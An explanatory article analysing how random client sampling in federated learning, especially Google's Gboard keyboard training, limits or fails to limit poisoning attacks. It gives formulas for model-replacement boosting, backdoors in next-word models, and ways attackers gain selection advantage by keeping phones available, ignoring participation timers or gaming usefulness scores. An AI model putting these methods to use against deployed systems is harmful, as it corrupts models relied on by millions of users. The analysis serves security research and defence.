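# How per-round client sampling affects poisoning attacks on federated learning

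## How a federated learning round works and what an attacker can change

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. A central server sends the current model to the devices, called "clients". The clients train it briefly on their own data and send back the results, which the server combines. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the term and the standard algorithm, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because the text people type and the photos they take are useful for training but private. Much of the public record on large deployments concerns Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, whose language models suggest the next word and help correct typing errors.

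The server never receives the training data, so it cannot check it. Someone who controls some of the phones can feed false data or false results into the training, which researchers call poisoning. A large deployment uses only a few hundred or a few thousand of its millions of phones in each round, so the attacker's phones take part only occasionally. Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives.

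### One round of federated averaging

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, divides a round into five steps. The server selects some of the currently eligible clients. The selected clients download the current model parameters and a training program. Each client runs the program on its local data, typically using stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to the parameters, each computed from a small batch of examples. The server then collects and combines the clients' updates. Finally, it uses the combined result to update the shared model, and the next round begins with a new selection.

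What a client sends is its update: the parameters it ended with minus the parameters it received. With a slight change of letters, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, write the server's part of the work as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \, \frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} d_k \, \Delta_k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} d_k}$$

Here $w_t$ and $w_{t+1}$ are the model parameters at the start and end of round $t$. $S_t$ is the set of $n$ clients that the server selected for the round from a pool of $N$. $\Delta_k$ is the update from client $k$, and $d_k$ is the number of training examples on that client. The fraction is the average of the updates, weighted by each client's number of training examples. The server learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the model moves along that average. When $\eta = 1$, the formula gives McMahan and colleagues' original version, in which the server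 averages the clients' trained models.

Suppose a model has one parameter, equal to 2.00, and a round has three clients. Two of them hold 10 examples each and send updates of +0.4 and 0. The third holds 20 examples and sends −0.1. The weighted average is (10 × 0.4 + 10 × 0 − 20 × 0.1) / 40 = 0.05, so the parameter becomes 2.05. A real model has millions of parameters, and the server computes this average for each one.

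McMahan and colleagues included client sampling in the algorithm for efficiency, so any protection it gives against poisoning is a side effect. They selected only a fraction of the clients in each round because adding more brought diminishing returns.

In cross-device federated learning, the clients are phones or other small devices. There are very many of them, and only a fraction is available at any time. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks. Avent and colleagues put their typical number at 2 to 100 and describe them as almost always available. All of them usually take part in every round, so $n = N$, and an attacker who controls one silo is present throughout. Sampling therefore hardly matters in the cross-silo case, and everything below concerns the cross-device case.

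### Round sizes and pools in production

Published round sizes have grown. In *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019) described Google's production system, in which tens of thousands of phones might announce themselves in a given period and the server typically invited a few hundred. In a survey the same year, Avent and colleagues gave orders of magnitude for the whole field, with 50 to 5,000 devices per round, a population of a million to ten billion, and 500 to 10,000 rounds to train a model. Sun and colleagues considered 10 million devices or more, with 100 to 1,000 per round, realistic for phones. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, a critical study of poisoning research, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) gave a figure of up to 5,000 per round, matching the top of the survey's range.

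Gboard has since exceeded that. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, required at least 6,500 phones to report in every round for the models they deployed. They set this minimum for differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one device's data can affect the finished model. The training achieves it by adding random noise, and a larger round allows more noise without making the model worse.

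Google trains a separate Gboard model for each language and region, and only phones in that group can contribute, so each model's pool is much smaller than the roughly one billion Gboard installations that Shejwalkar and colleagues cite. Xu and colleagues estimated these pools at between 0.8 and 16.6 million devices, though they say they cannot measure them precisely. An attacker whose phones all use European Portuguese would control a far larger share of that model's pool than of all Gboard installations.

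### Who gets into a round

In the system that Bonawitz and colleagues describe, a phone runs the training software only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi. It then checks in with the server. The server uses reservoir sampling, a standard way to draw a fixed-size random sample from a stream of arrivals, to pick a subset of the phones connected at that moment. It tells the others when to try again. In large pools, the server randomizes these return times to keep the phones from all arriving together, and adjusts them to daily charging patterns. The server ignores responses from selected phones that arrive too late, and it abandons the round if too few phones respond.

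The server therefore draws at random from the phones connected at the time, not from the whole pool. The difference can be large. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, the newest account of Gboard's training, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a Japanese model for which the older system ran 3,000 rounds of 6,500 devices over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million devices that were available at some point in that period, only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received work from the server, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. The rounds had 19.5 million places in total, so each contributing device filled about 2.3 on average. Daly and colleagues report that phones had a better chance of selection if they were available more often or at unpopular hours. An attacker who keeps its phones on a charger day and night should therefore be selected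 more often than its share of the pool implies.

There is a ceiling on this. Gboard's privacy guarantee depends on how often one device can take part, so Xu and colleagues put a timer on the phone: after contributing, it has to wait a set number of hours before it is eligible again. Two numbers describe the result, the smallest gap in rounds between two appearances of the same device and the largest number of appearances by any one device. The pool size limits the gap. If 4.21 million phones fill rounds of 6,500, they can fill about 647 rounds before somebody has to come back. With a timer of 24 hours the Spanish model had reached a gap of 313 rounds, and with 144 hours it reached 526. These are five of the next-word models that Xu and colleagues trained, all with rounds of at least 6,500:

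| Model | Rounds | Estimated pool (millions) | Timer (hours) | Smallest gap (rounds) | Most appearances by one device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 530 | 0.83 | 48 | 54 | 8 |
| German, Germany | 930 | 3.24 | 48 | 212 | 4 |
| Spanish, Spain | 1,900 | 4.21 | 144 | 526 | 3 |
| English, United States | 2,800 | 13 | 48 | 371 | 7 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 3,600 | 16.6 | 144 | 909 | 3 |

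Later work kept the rule. *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (2024) reports Indian and American English models that Google trained for 1,200 rounds with the same kind of timer. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) treats a minimum separation between a client's appearances as the practical pattern for federated learning, because a client's availability depends on outside circumstances.

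So an individual phone appears only a few times in a training run, with dozens or hundreds of rounds in between. An attacker who wants to take part more often needs more phones or a way around the timer, which runs on the phone itself. Xu and colleagues claim their privacy guarantee only for "well-behaved clients", and a phone whose software the attacker has replaced may not be one. Google's system uses Android's remote attestation, which helps the server confirm that a genuine device is running the genuine app. Bonawitz and colleagues say this gives some protection against poisoning from compromised devices, but they leave aside the case of people who use unmodified phones to feed in slanted content.

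### What a compromised client can change

Attacks differ in their aim. Untargeted poisoning tries to lower the model's overall accuracy, so that the keyboard's suggestions get worse for everybody. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that even a small loss can be worth causing, because a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy can't easily tell that it could have reached 85%. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses, while the model works normally on all others. Sun and colleagues give two examples, a keyboard that suggests one particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is" and an image classifier that labels certain green cars as birds.

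Poisoning attacks also differ in what the attacker can change. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training examples on the phone, for instance by typing the restaurant's name after that phrase hundreds of times, and the app's own code turns them into an update. The attacker does not need to break into the phone's software, but can only send an update that some set of examples could produce. A common untargeted attack is label flipping, which in a task with ten classes numbered 0 to 9 relabels every example of class $y$ as class $9 - y$.

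In model poisoning the attacker controls the software and sends whatever numbers it likes. This makes a much stronger move possible, one that Sun and colleagues take from earlier work on backdoors. The attacker trains a backdoored model $w^*$ and then asks which update would make the server's average land on it. The answer is

$$\Delta = \beta \, (w^* - w_t), \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} d_k}{\eta \, d_a}$$

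where $d_a$ is the number of examples on the attacker's client. The boost factor $\beta$ cancels the dilution by everybody else. In the three-client example, let the first client be compromised and let the attacker want the parameter at 3.00. The client holds 10 of the 40 examples, so $\beta = 4$, and instead of a change of 1.0 it sends 4.0. The average comes to (40 + 0 − 2) / 40 = 0.95 and the parameter to 2.95. It misses the target only by what the honest clients contributed, which is little once the model has nearly finished learning. In a round of 1,000 clients with equal data, $\beta$ is 1,000. Against a plain average, then, one model-poisoning client in one round can be enough to replace the model, however large the round.

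The aggregation rule therefore matters a great deal. The simplest defense is norm bounding, in which the server sets a limit $\tau$ on the length of an update (its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and multiplies any longer update by $\tau$ divided by its length. In the example, a limit of 0.5 shrinks the attacker's update from 4.0 to 0.5, and the parameter ends at about 2.08 instead of 2.95. Scaling does not change the update's direction, and an attacker who knows the limit can send an update that just meets it. But the attacker can no longer make up for controlling few clients by sending very large updates.

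Robust aggregation goes further and discards or limits the updates that look unlike the rest. The trimmed mean does this separately for each parameter. It sorts the submitted values, drops the $m$ largest and the $m$ smallest, and averages the remainder. With $m = 1$ and the values 4.0, 0 and −0.1, only the 0 is left. Multi-Krum works on whole updates. It selects the updates closest to their neighbours, one at a time, and averages them. Shejwalkar and colleagues define $m$ in both rules as the number of compromised clients in the round. Under random selection, that number changes from round to round and the server does not know it. The rules also require more computation. For Multi-Krum, the computation grows with the square of the number of clients in the round, which is an obstacle when there are thousands.

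Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the plain average was the only aggregation rule used in practice. This is no longer true of Gboard, which changed its rule for privacy rather than to stop attackers. Differential privacy requires a cap on each device's contribution, so the training that Xu and colleagues describe clips every update, with a limit of 5 for the British English model, and then adds noise to the sum. It also counts every phone equally instead of weighting by number of examples. Since 2023 Google has required differential privacy for all new Gboard language models, so their training also includes norm bounding.

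It is less clear how well the bound would hold against a hostile phone, because the phone does the clipping in the algorithm that Xu and colleagues publish. A server that can read the individual updates could clip them again. Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, the server can neither clip individual updates nor compare them with one another. The clients would have to prove that their hidden updates are short enough, and in 2019 Sun and colleagues listed doing this efficiently as an open problem. Xu and colleagues used secure aggregation for two of their more than twenty models.

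### What the attacker sees, and how many devices it has

To compute the boosted update, the attacker needs $w_t$, the model in that round, which the server sends only to the clients it has selected. Users' phones run an earlier release, and Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that querying it gives no insight into the model in training. So the attacker sees the current training model only in rounds when the server selects at least one of its devices. Between those rounds, honest clients' updates keep changing the parameters, and the attacker has to guess how. A data poisoner avoids this problem because it never needs to see the model.

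The gap between training and use also matters to the attacker because users never get the intermediate models. Avent and colleagues describe how engineers usually evaluate the candidate models, test the best one against the previous version on some users, and then release it to the rest in stages. An attacker gains nothing by ruining the model in round 400 if it has recovered by round 2,000, when the engineers pick the version to release. If the attacker ruins it in the last round, it will probably fail the tests. A backdoor has to be present in the released version and go unnoticed until then.

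Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that the compromised fraction $M$ of the pool is plausibly at most about 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. That would be 10,000 and 1,000 devices in a pool of 10 million phones, and about 830 and 83 in the pool for European Portuguese. They base the figures on surveys and discussions among practitioners, and support them with the cost of an attack. An attacker would have to buy phones at about 25 dollars each and break their protections, or rent or build a network of hijacked ones, and then pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator can keep out large numbers of fake clients. The figures don't come from a count of compromised phones in a real deployment, and two of the four authors work at Google, which operates such a system. Earlier work on untargeted poisoning mostly assumed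 20% to 50%, which for an app with a billion installations means hundreds of millions of phones.

### Gboard's newer design

Google has begun to change the arrangement described so far. In the system that Daly and colleagues presented in September 2026, which now trains Gboard models, phones no longer compute updates. Each phone uploads its encrypted training data once, and training runs on the server inside trusted execution environments. These are hardware-protected areas whose contents the operator cannot read and whose software outsiders can inspect. Training still proceeds in rounds of 6,500 devices, but the program has all the uploads before it starts, so it can set which devices' data go into each round.

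It uses that freedom to spread each device's appearances as evenly as possible. For an English model with 11.8 million uploads and 5,000 rounds, each device's data appeared at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. Under the older system, a device's data appeared up to eight times, at least 561 rounds apart. Training for the Japanese model used all 17.8 million uploads, whereas the older system had reached 8.5 million devices.

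A compromised phone has no update to forge and never receives the model being trained, so an attacker cannot use it for model poisoning. Nor can the phone interfere with clipping, which happens out of its reach. The attacker can still upload false data, and those data enter training more reliably than before. In the Japanese run, every upload was used in training, and the phone did not have to be connected at a particular moment.

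## How often a compromised client is selected

How often an attacker gets into training depends on how the server selects clients. The simplest assumption is a uniform draw, in which every set of $n$ devices in the pool is equally likely to be chosen for the round. In practice, phones do not get equal chances, as Google's Japanese model shows. The uniform case is still worth working out because published estimates usually assume it, and because most departures from it change only one number, the compromised share of the devices the server actually draws from.

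### The uniform draw

Let the attacker control $K = MN$ of the $N$ devices. The server draws $n$ different devices, so the number of compromised clients in the round, $A$, follows a hypergeometric distribution, as Sun and colleagues note:

$$P(A = j) = \frac{\binom{K}{j}\binom{N-K}{n-j}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways the server could choose $n$ devices for a round. The numerator is the number of those choices with exactly $j$ compromised devices and $n-j$ honest ones. The average of $A$ is $Mn$.

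When the round is a tiny part of the pool, taking one device out hardly changes the odds for the next. The binomial distribution, which treats the $n$ places as independent draws, then gives almost the same result:

$$P(A = j) \approx \binom{n}{j} M^j (1-M)^{n-j}$$

Setting $j = 0$ gives the chance that the round has no compromised client, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that it has at least one:

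$$p = P(A \geq 1) \approx 1 - (1-M)^n$$

If an attacker controls 1,000 phones in a pool of 10 million, a round of 300 phones contains 0.03 compromised clients on average. The chance of at least one is $1 - 0.9999^{300}$, or about 3%. The pool and round sizes are roughly those of the system Bonawitz and colleagues were running in 2019, which had about 10 million daily active devices spread over several applications. The attacker's share of the pool is 0.01%, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible for model poisoning.

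If the server samples clients independently each round, the number of rounds until the attacker is next selected follows a geometric distribution. The wait lasts exactly $t$ rounds with probability $(1-p)^{t-1}p$, and the average is $1/p$, here 34 rounds. Individual waits vary widely. About half end within 23 rounds, and one in twenty lasts more than 100. The distribution is memoryless, so an attacker that has already waited 50 rounds still waits another 34 on average. Over a run of 3,000 rounds, the attacker will be selected about 89 times, but it cannot choose when.

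*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (Yoo and Kwak, 2022) uses a common approximation for the average wait, $1/(Mn)$. The paper states that this holds when compromised devices are a small part of the pool and a round contains at most one of them. In the example, the approximation gives 33.3 rounds and the exact value is 33.8. With 1% of the pool compromised, it gives a third of a round, which is impossible because the wait can't be shorter than one round. The approximation is already inaccurate at $Mn = 1$, where it implies an attacker in every round. With random sampling, more than a third of rounds would have no attacker and about a quarter would have two or more.

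### One phone, any phone, or several at once

The server may select one particular compromised phone, at least one of the attacker's phones, or several of them in the same round. These events have very different probabilities, but discussions of how rarely an attacker appears often mix them up.

A particular phone has a chance of $n/N$ of being selected in each round, or about 1 in 33,000 in the example. Over 3,000 rounds, it has a 9% chance of being selected at least once. The attacker with 1,000 such phones has at least one selected in one round in 34, and two or more in only about one round in 2,300. The table gives the same quantities for other values, all with a pool of 10 million phones.

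| Round size | Compromised fraction | Compromised phones | Average number per round | Rounds with at least one | Average wait (rounds) | Rounds with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.03 | 3% | 34 | 0.04% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.3 | 26% | 3.9 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | 3 | 95% | 1.05 | 80% |
| 5,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 2.5 | 9% |

The relevant selection probability depends on the attack. An attacker who replaces the model with one boosted update needs any one of their phones to be selected. If the attack divides its work among several clients, they must be selected in the same round. The probability that a particular phone is selected matters mostly to an attacker who has only one, because an attacker with many can share what they learn from one phone with the rest.

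In the last row of the table, at least one of the same 1,000 compromised phones is selected in 3% of rounds with 300 clients, 39% of rounds with 5,000, and 48% of rounds with Gboard's 6,500. A small attacker is therefore present much more often in large rounds, although each of its updates counts for less in the average.

The pool size $N$ does not appear in the formula for $p$ and matters only because it determines how many phones a given fraction represents. But an attacker's cost depends on the number of phones, not the fraction. In the European Portuguese pool of about 830,000 devices, 1,000 compromised phones make up 0.12%. With rounds of 6,500, the average round would contain nearly eight of them, and fewer than one round in a thousand would contain none. So the same attacker that appears in 3% of rounds with a pool of 10 million and rounds of 300 would appear in almost every round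 when the model is for a language with a small pool.

### Two published calculations

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on poisoning exaggerates the danger by assuming that attackers take part on schedule. It supports this with two short calculations for a simulation in which the server randomly selects 10 of 100 clients each round. The general argument is sound, but neither calculation is quite right.

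One of them concerns an attack that lasts five rounds in a row. Chen and colleagues raise the selection rate of 10% to the fifth power and get 0.001%, which they call "almost impossible". This is the chance that the server selects one particular client in five particular rounds. It fits an attacker with a single client. But the same paper treats attackers who control 1% to 10% of the clients as realistic, and 10% means ten clients. The chance that a round includes at least one of the ten is

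$$1 - \binom{90}{10} \Big/ \binom{100}{10} \approx 0.67$$

and the fifth power of that is about 13%. With five compromised clients it is about 1.2%. Nor does the attacker usually need five rounds fixed in advance, since any five in a row will do. With ten of the 100 clients, its first such streak is complete after about 19 rounds on average.

At production scale, the conclusion of Chen and colleagues holds for small rounds but less well for large ones. If an attacker controls 1,000 phones in a pool of 10 million and each round samples 300, the chance that at least one of the attacker's phones is selected in each of five given rounds is about one in 44 million. With rounds of 5,000, the chance is 0.9%, and the attacker can expect to be present in five consecutive rounds for the first time within about 170 rounds.

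In the other calculation, Chen and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs 71 of the 100 clients for a 99% chance of having at least four in a round. That number is correct for the binomial distribution, which assumes the server could pick the same client twice in a round. But the server picks ten different clients, so the hypergeometric distribution applies, and it gives 69. Drawing without replacement makes the number of compromised clients vary slightly less around its average, so slightly fewer are enough.

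The difference of two clients is minor compared with the effect of the simulated round's size. Four clients are 40% of a round of ten, so the attacker needs most of the pool to have a 99% chance of getting at least four selected. In a round of 300 drawn from 10 million, the attacker needs only about 3.3% of the pool for the same chance, so "71 of 100" does not carry over to a large deployment as a percentage. But 3.3% is still some 330,000 phones, far more than the 1,000 that Shejwalkar and colleagues think plausible, so an attack that depends on four clients in every round remains unrealistic. An attack that needs only one client per round has a much lower threshold even in the simulation, where 36 of the 100 clients are enough for a 99% chance.

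### Phones that are available more often

The uniform formulas need only a small change when some phones have better chances than others. Suppose a compromised phone is $w$ times as likely as an honest one to get a given place in the round. The formulas still work if the compromised fraction $M$ gives way to

$$M' = \frac{wM}{wM + 1 - M}$$

which for a small attacker is close to $wM$. With $w = 4$, the 1,000 phones in the example act like 4,000. They appear in 11% of the rounds of 300 instead of 3%, or about once in nine.

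The figures from Daly and colleagues for the Japanese model suggest an attacker could gain roughly a fourfold advantage. The 8.5 million contributing devices filled about 4.2 times as many places each as the average for all 35.5 million available devices. If all available devices had had equal chances, about 15 million would have contributed. An attacker whose phones all did as well as the average contributor would have the same advantage. The estimate is crude because the contributors' average leaves out phones that were merely unlucky, and part of the shortfall from 15 million came from phones that received work but never finished it. But an attacker who leaves its phones plugged in and on Wi-Fi avoids those interruptions too.

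The chance of selecting a compromised phone also depends on the time of day. Bonawitz and colleagues saw four times as many phones taking part at the peak as at the low point, in a population mostly in the United States, because people charge their phones at night. As a hypothetical example with the same ratio, if a fifth of the honest phones are connected at the peak and a twentieth at the low point, an attacker's 1,000 always-connected phones make up 0.05% of connected devices at the peak and 0.2% at the low point. At least one of them would be selected in 14% of rounds at the peak and 45% at the low point. The server may run fewer rounds when fewer phones are connected, which would reduce the attacker's gain.

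A phone also has to finish in time for its update to count. In Bonawitz and colleagues' system, 6% to 10% of the selected phones dropped out, so the server typically invited 130% of the number it wanted and ignored the slowest. If it invites 390 phones for a round of 300, an invited honest phone has about a 77% chance of getting its update into the average, and a phone that always answers early has nearly a 100% chance. Answering early therefore improves the attacker's chances by at most a factor of 1.3. Attacks that need extra computation can reduce those chances, because Chen and colleagues point out that the added work slows the attacker's clients, and slow clients miss the deadline.

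### The experiment of Tolpegin and colleagues

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of what an attacker gains when its clients are available more often than honest ones. They reasoned that an attacker could make its phones available when few honest phones meet Gboard's conditions for training.

Tolpegin and colleagues simulated 50 clients over 200 rounds, with five clients selected per round. They used two standard collections of small images, CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and spread the data evenly over the clients. The attacker used label flipping on a single class, for instance relabelling all the airplane images in its data as birds. The researchers measured the attacked class's recall, the share of its test images that the model still labelled correctly.

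They had already found that the attack's effect depended heavily on when the compromised clients took part. When these clients took part only before round 75, recall recovered soon after they left, though a few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds. When they took part only from round 75 on, recall fluctuated with the number of compromised clients in each round. An increase of three or four from one round to the next could cut recall by 40% to 60%, and a similar decrease raised it by about as much. The last round of training mattered most. With 10% of clients compromised, final recall was on average 12 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST when at least one compromised client was in the last round than when none was.

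In the availability experiment, the attacker again started at round 75. Each place in a round went to a compromised client with probability $\alpha$, as long as any were left. Tolpegin and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 0.9 and averaged recall over the last 125 rounds and three repetitions. With at least 10% of the clients compromised, recall fell by more than 20% in some settings, and the loss was largest at $\alpha = 0.9$. With less than 10% compromised, raising $\alpha$ made little difference.

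The small number of compromised clients explains both results. Ten percent of 50 clients is five, enough to fill a round. Uniform sampling would select an average of 0.5 of them per round, compared with three at $\alpha = 0.6$ and 4.5 at $\alpha = 0.9$. At 4%, only two clients are compromised, and both are already in about 91% of rounds at $\alpha = 0.6$, so making them more available can add almost nothing.

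The experiment shows that availability can turn a minority of the pool into a majority of the round, and that damage from label flipping closely follows the attacker's presence. It does not show how much availability would help an attacker in a large deployment. For 10% of the pool to take 60% of the places, a compromised client has to be 13.5 times as likely as an honest one to get each place. For 0.01% of the pool to do the same, the factor has to be about 15,000, and no published production figure comes near that. An attacker whose effect lasts only while it is present would also need a client in the last round. Under uniform sampling, the chance of that is 42% in the simulation, where 10% of clients are compromised, and 3% in the pool of 10 million with 1,000 compromised phones and rounds of 300.

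### Limits on repeat participation

Operators had reasons other than poisoning to keep the same phones from returning too often. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) describes an early Gboard system in which the server gave each client a minimum delay before it should check in again, so that no device would be over-represented. The later timer is stricter because it makes a phone ineligible until the timer runs out.

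If all phones obey the timer, it limits how much an attacker can gain by keeping compromised phones available. Daly and colleagues used a 144-hour timer for one English Gboard model. Five thousand rounds of 6,500 devices, spread evenly over 11.8 million devices, would give each device about 2.75 appearances. The timer allowed at most eight, so a phone could get no more than about three times its even share, however long it sat on its charger.

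The limit is looser when rounds are small. Bonawitz and colleagues mention an early Gboard model that trained for 3,000 rounds in five days, or 600 a day. At that rate, a six-day wait lasts 3,600 rounds, while the average phone in the example is selected once in about 33,000. The timer would therefore let a phone participate about nine times as often as average. A thousand compromised phones that returned as soon as their timers expired would average 0.28 per round and appear in about 24% of rounds. The 45% reached in quiet hours could not last, because phones would have to wait days after contributing.

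A timer changes little for an attacker whose phones are available no more often than honest ones. It keeps the same phone from being selected twice in quick succession, but another of the attacker's phones can be selected in the next round, and honest phones have to wait just as long.

This changes if the attacker's phones ignore the timer while honest phones obey it. The European Portuguese model had a 48-hour timer, during which at least 54 rounds of 6,500 clients went by, so about 350,000 phones, or 42% of the pool, were waiting at any time. A phone that skipped its wait would compete only with the remaining 58%, which alone would make it 1.7 times as likely to be selected, and it could also return immediately. The other controls on the phone have the same weakness. Bonawitz and colleagues write that a device "attempts to respect" the return time that the server suggests, but a modified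 app could ignore it, which leaves attestation as the main obstacle.

Apple's simpler system, described in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021), gives each task a sampling likelihood that controls how many devices attempt it. If every phone in the example joined a round independently with probability 0.00003, the attacker with 1,000 phones would again have at least one phone in about 3% of rounds. But if each phone makes this random draw, the attacker can program its phones to skip the draw and try to join every round, and the server would need another check to detect this.

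In Gboard's newer design, phones only upload data, so the attacker's advantage moves to the upload stage. For the Japanese model, that stage lasted about six days, and a phone that missed it could not contribute to any part of the training run. Most of the available devices that did not upload had no eligible data. An attacker can always produce eligible data, so its share of the uploads should exceed its share of the available phones. If 0.01% of the uploads are false and the schedule distributes them randomly, about 48% of rounds with 6,500 uploads each will contain at least one false upload.

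### Training without rounds

*SecureAFL* (2026) describes asynchronous federated learning, in which the server updates the model as soon as any client's update arrives, instead of waiting for a group of clients to finish. Meta's Papaya system works similarly. According to Daly and colleagues, devices compute and upload their results independently, and the server weights each result when adding it to the model.

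In asynchronous training, the attacker's share of updates depends on how fast its devices send them. If all devices send updates at the same rate and 0.01% are compromised, one update in 10,000 comes from the attacker, as in the synchronous example. If the attacker's devices send updates ten times as often as honest ones, the share rises to about one in 1,000. Synchronous rounds limit this advantage because even a fast device can contribute only once per round. An asynchronous server needs an explicit limit on how often a device may contribute. The server also has more difficulty detecting attackers, because updates arrive one at a time and it has no round of others to compare them with.

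### Selecting clients for their usefulness

In all the systems described so far, the server chooses clients without considering their data or updates. Much research proposes choosing the most useful clients instead, so that the model learns faster. *Lotto* (2024), a paper on protecting the selection step against a dishonest server, sets the standard that any such method should select compromised clients in proportion to their share of the pool. Selection by usefulness can violate this standard even when the server is honest, because a client can affect its own usefulness score.

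The best-known method is Oort, which ranks clients by a combination of data quality and speed. *FLAME* (2022), a method for people who own several devices, favours devices that finish in time, have used little energy, and have a high training loss, meaning that the current model fits their data badly. False labels raise the loss because they don't match the model's predictions, so a client that flips labels would appear to have especially useful training data. An attacker that controls the software could also report whatever loss and speed get it selected.

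*Oort* (2020) provides some protection by dropping a client from selection after a given number of rounds, capping every score (for example, at the 95th percentile), and picking at random among the high scorers. The cap keeps a client from winning selection by reporting an enormous score, but a thousand clients could still all report scores just below it. If a tenth of a pool of 10 million qualified as high scorers and all thousand of the attacker's phones were among them, the attacker's share of the candidates would rise from 0.01% to 0.1%. With 300 clients per round, the attacker would then have at least one phone in 26% of rounds instead of 3%.

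Attackers can also exploit methods that favor harmless-looking clients. The survey *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) gives the example of a rule that prefers the smallest updates. A client that trains its backdoor with a very low learning rate sends a very small update, so the server picks it over honest clients. Under reputation-based rules, according to *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023), attackers can behave well until they have a good reputation, then get selected constantly while they send malicious updates. The paper's defense makes a client's chance of selection depend on both its whole record and its last ten selections, so a good record in only one of them isn't enough.

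Large deployments have almost no records of this kind. Under the older Gboard system, the most frequently selected phones appeared between three and eight times in a whole training run, so none would have had ten selections to judge. The same paper acknowledges that its rule chooses almost at random in the early rounds, when the server knows little about any client. With millions of phones, it would do so for the entire run. Bonawitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their protocol could support more sophisticated selection than the random draw they used.

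## What share of a round the attacker gets

When the server selects some of the attacker's phones, they still share the round with every honest phone in it. If $A$ of the $n$ places go to compromised clients, the attacker's share of the round is $A/n$. Under a uniform draw the average of $A$ is $Mn$, so the average share is

$$E\left[\frac{A}{n}\right] = \frac{Mn}{n} = M$$

The round size cancels. An attacker with 1,000 phones in a pool of 10 million holds 0.01% of the places on average, whether a round has 300 clients or 5,000. What changes with the round size is how far a single round strays from that average:

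$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{A}{n}\right) = \frac{M(1-M)}{n} \cdot \frac{N-n}{N-1} \approx \frac{M}{n}$$

The first factor is the variance for $n$ independent draws. The second corrects for the server never picking the same device twice in a round. It is close to 1 when the round is a tiny part of the pool, and it falls to 0 when the server selects every device, because the attacker then has exactly its share $M$ of every round. The approximation on the right holds for a small attacker and a large pool.

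With rounds of 300, the attacker with 1,000 phones has no share in 97% of rounds. In nearly all the others it has one client, which is 0.33% of the round and 33 times its average share. With rounds of 5,000, it has no share in 61% of rounds, 0.02% in another 30%, and more than that in the remaining 9%. The round size changes how the attacker's share is spread over time, but not the total it gets on average. Over 3,000 rounds, about 90 selections of its phones at 1/300 each add up to 0.3, as do 1,500 selections at 1/5,000 each.

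When $M$ is small, many rounds contain no compromised client, but the attacker's share of the rounds where it does appear is larger than its average. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness they found to client sampling because it produces these empty rounds, a common explanation of why large deployments resist poisoning. If the attacker's effect were proportional to its share, however, the empty rounds would not reduce its total effect. They can help only if the effect is not proportional to the share or depends on timing, for example because honest training removes it between the attacker's appearances.

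In a plain average over $n$ equally weighted clients, each update counts for $1/n$, so one malicious update has a tenth of the effect in a round of 3,000 clients that it has in a round of 300. The larger round also contains ten times as many compromised clients on average, so their expected combined share stays the same. An experiment that places exactly one attacker in every round instead dilutes the attack as the round grows. The attacker makes up 3.3% of a round of 30 clients but only 0.33% of a round of 300, which makes it ten times weaker.

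All of this assumes that the server weights every client equally. If it weights updates by the number of training examples instead, a client with more data than average gets more than $1/n$ of the weight. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it plausible for a data poisoner to put up to 100 times the average amount of data on a phone. In a round of 300, one such phone would have about 25% of the total weight. Gboard weights phones equally, which prevents this. Capping the number of examples the server credits to each client would limit it.

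### One appearance against a plain average

The cancellation also assumes that the attacker's updates are about as large as other clients'. A plain average does not enforce this, so one boosted update can replace the whole model. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) calls this attack model replacement. With equally weighted clients, the boost factor is $n/\eta$, where $n$ is the round size and $\eta$ is the server learning rate. This boost exactly offsets the dilution from averaging, so the attacker's share of the places no longer matters. The honest updates remain in the average, but the paper argues that late in training they point in different directions and mostly cancel.

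A low server rate makes the multiplier larger than the round size. In the image experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the server selected 10 of 100 participants and moved the model only a tenth of the way towards the average of the selected clients' models, so $\eta = 0.1$ and the attacker multiplied its update by $n/\eta = 100$. Their other experiment trained a next-word predictor on the posts of 83,293 Reddit users. The server selected 100 users per round and moved the model almost the whole way to the average, so the multiplier was again about 100.

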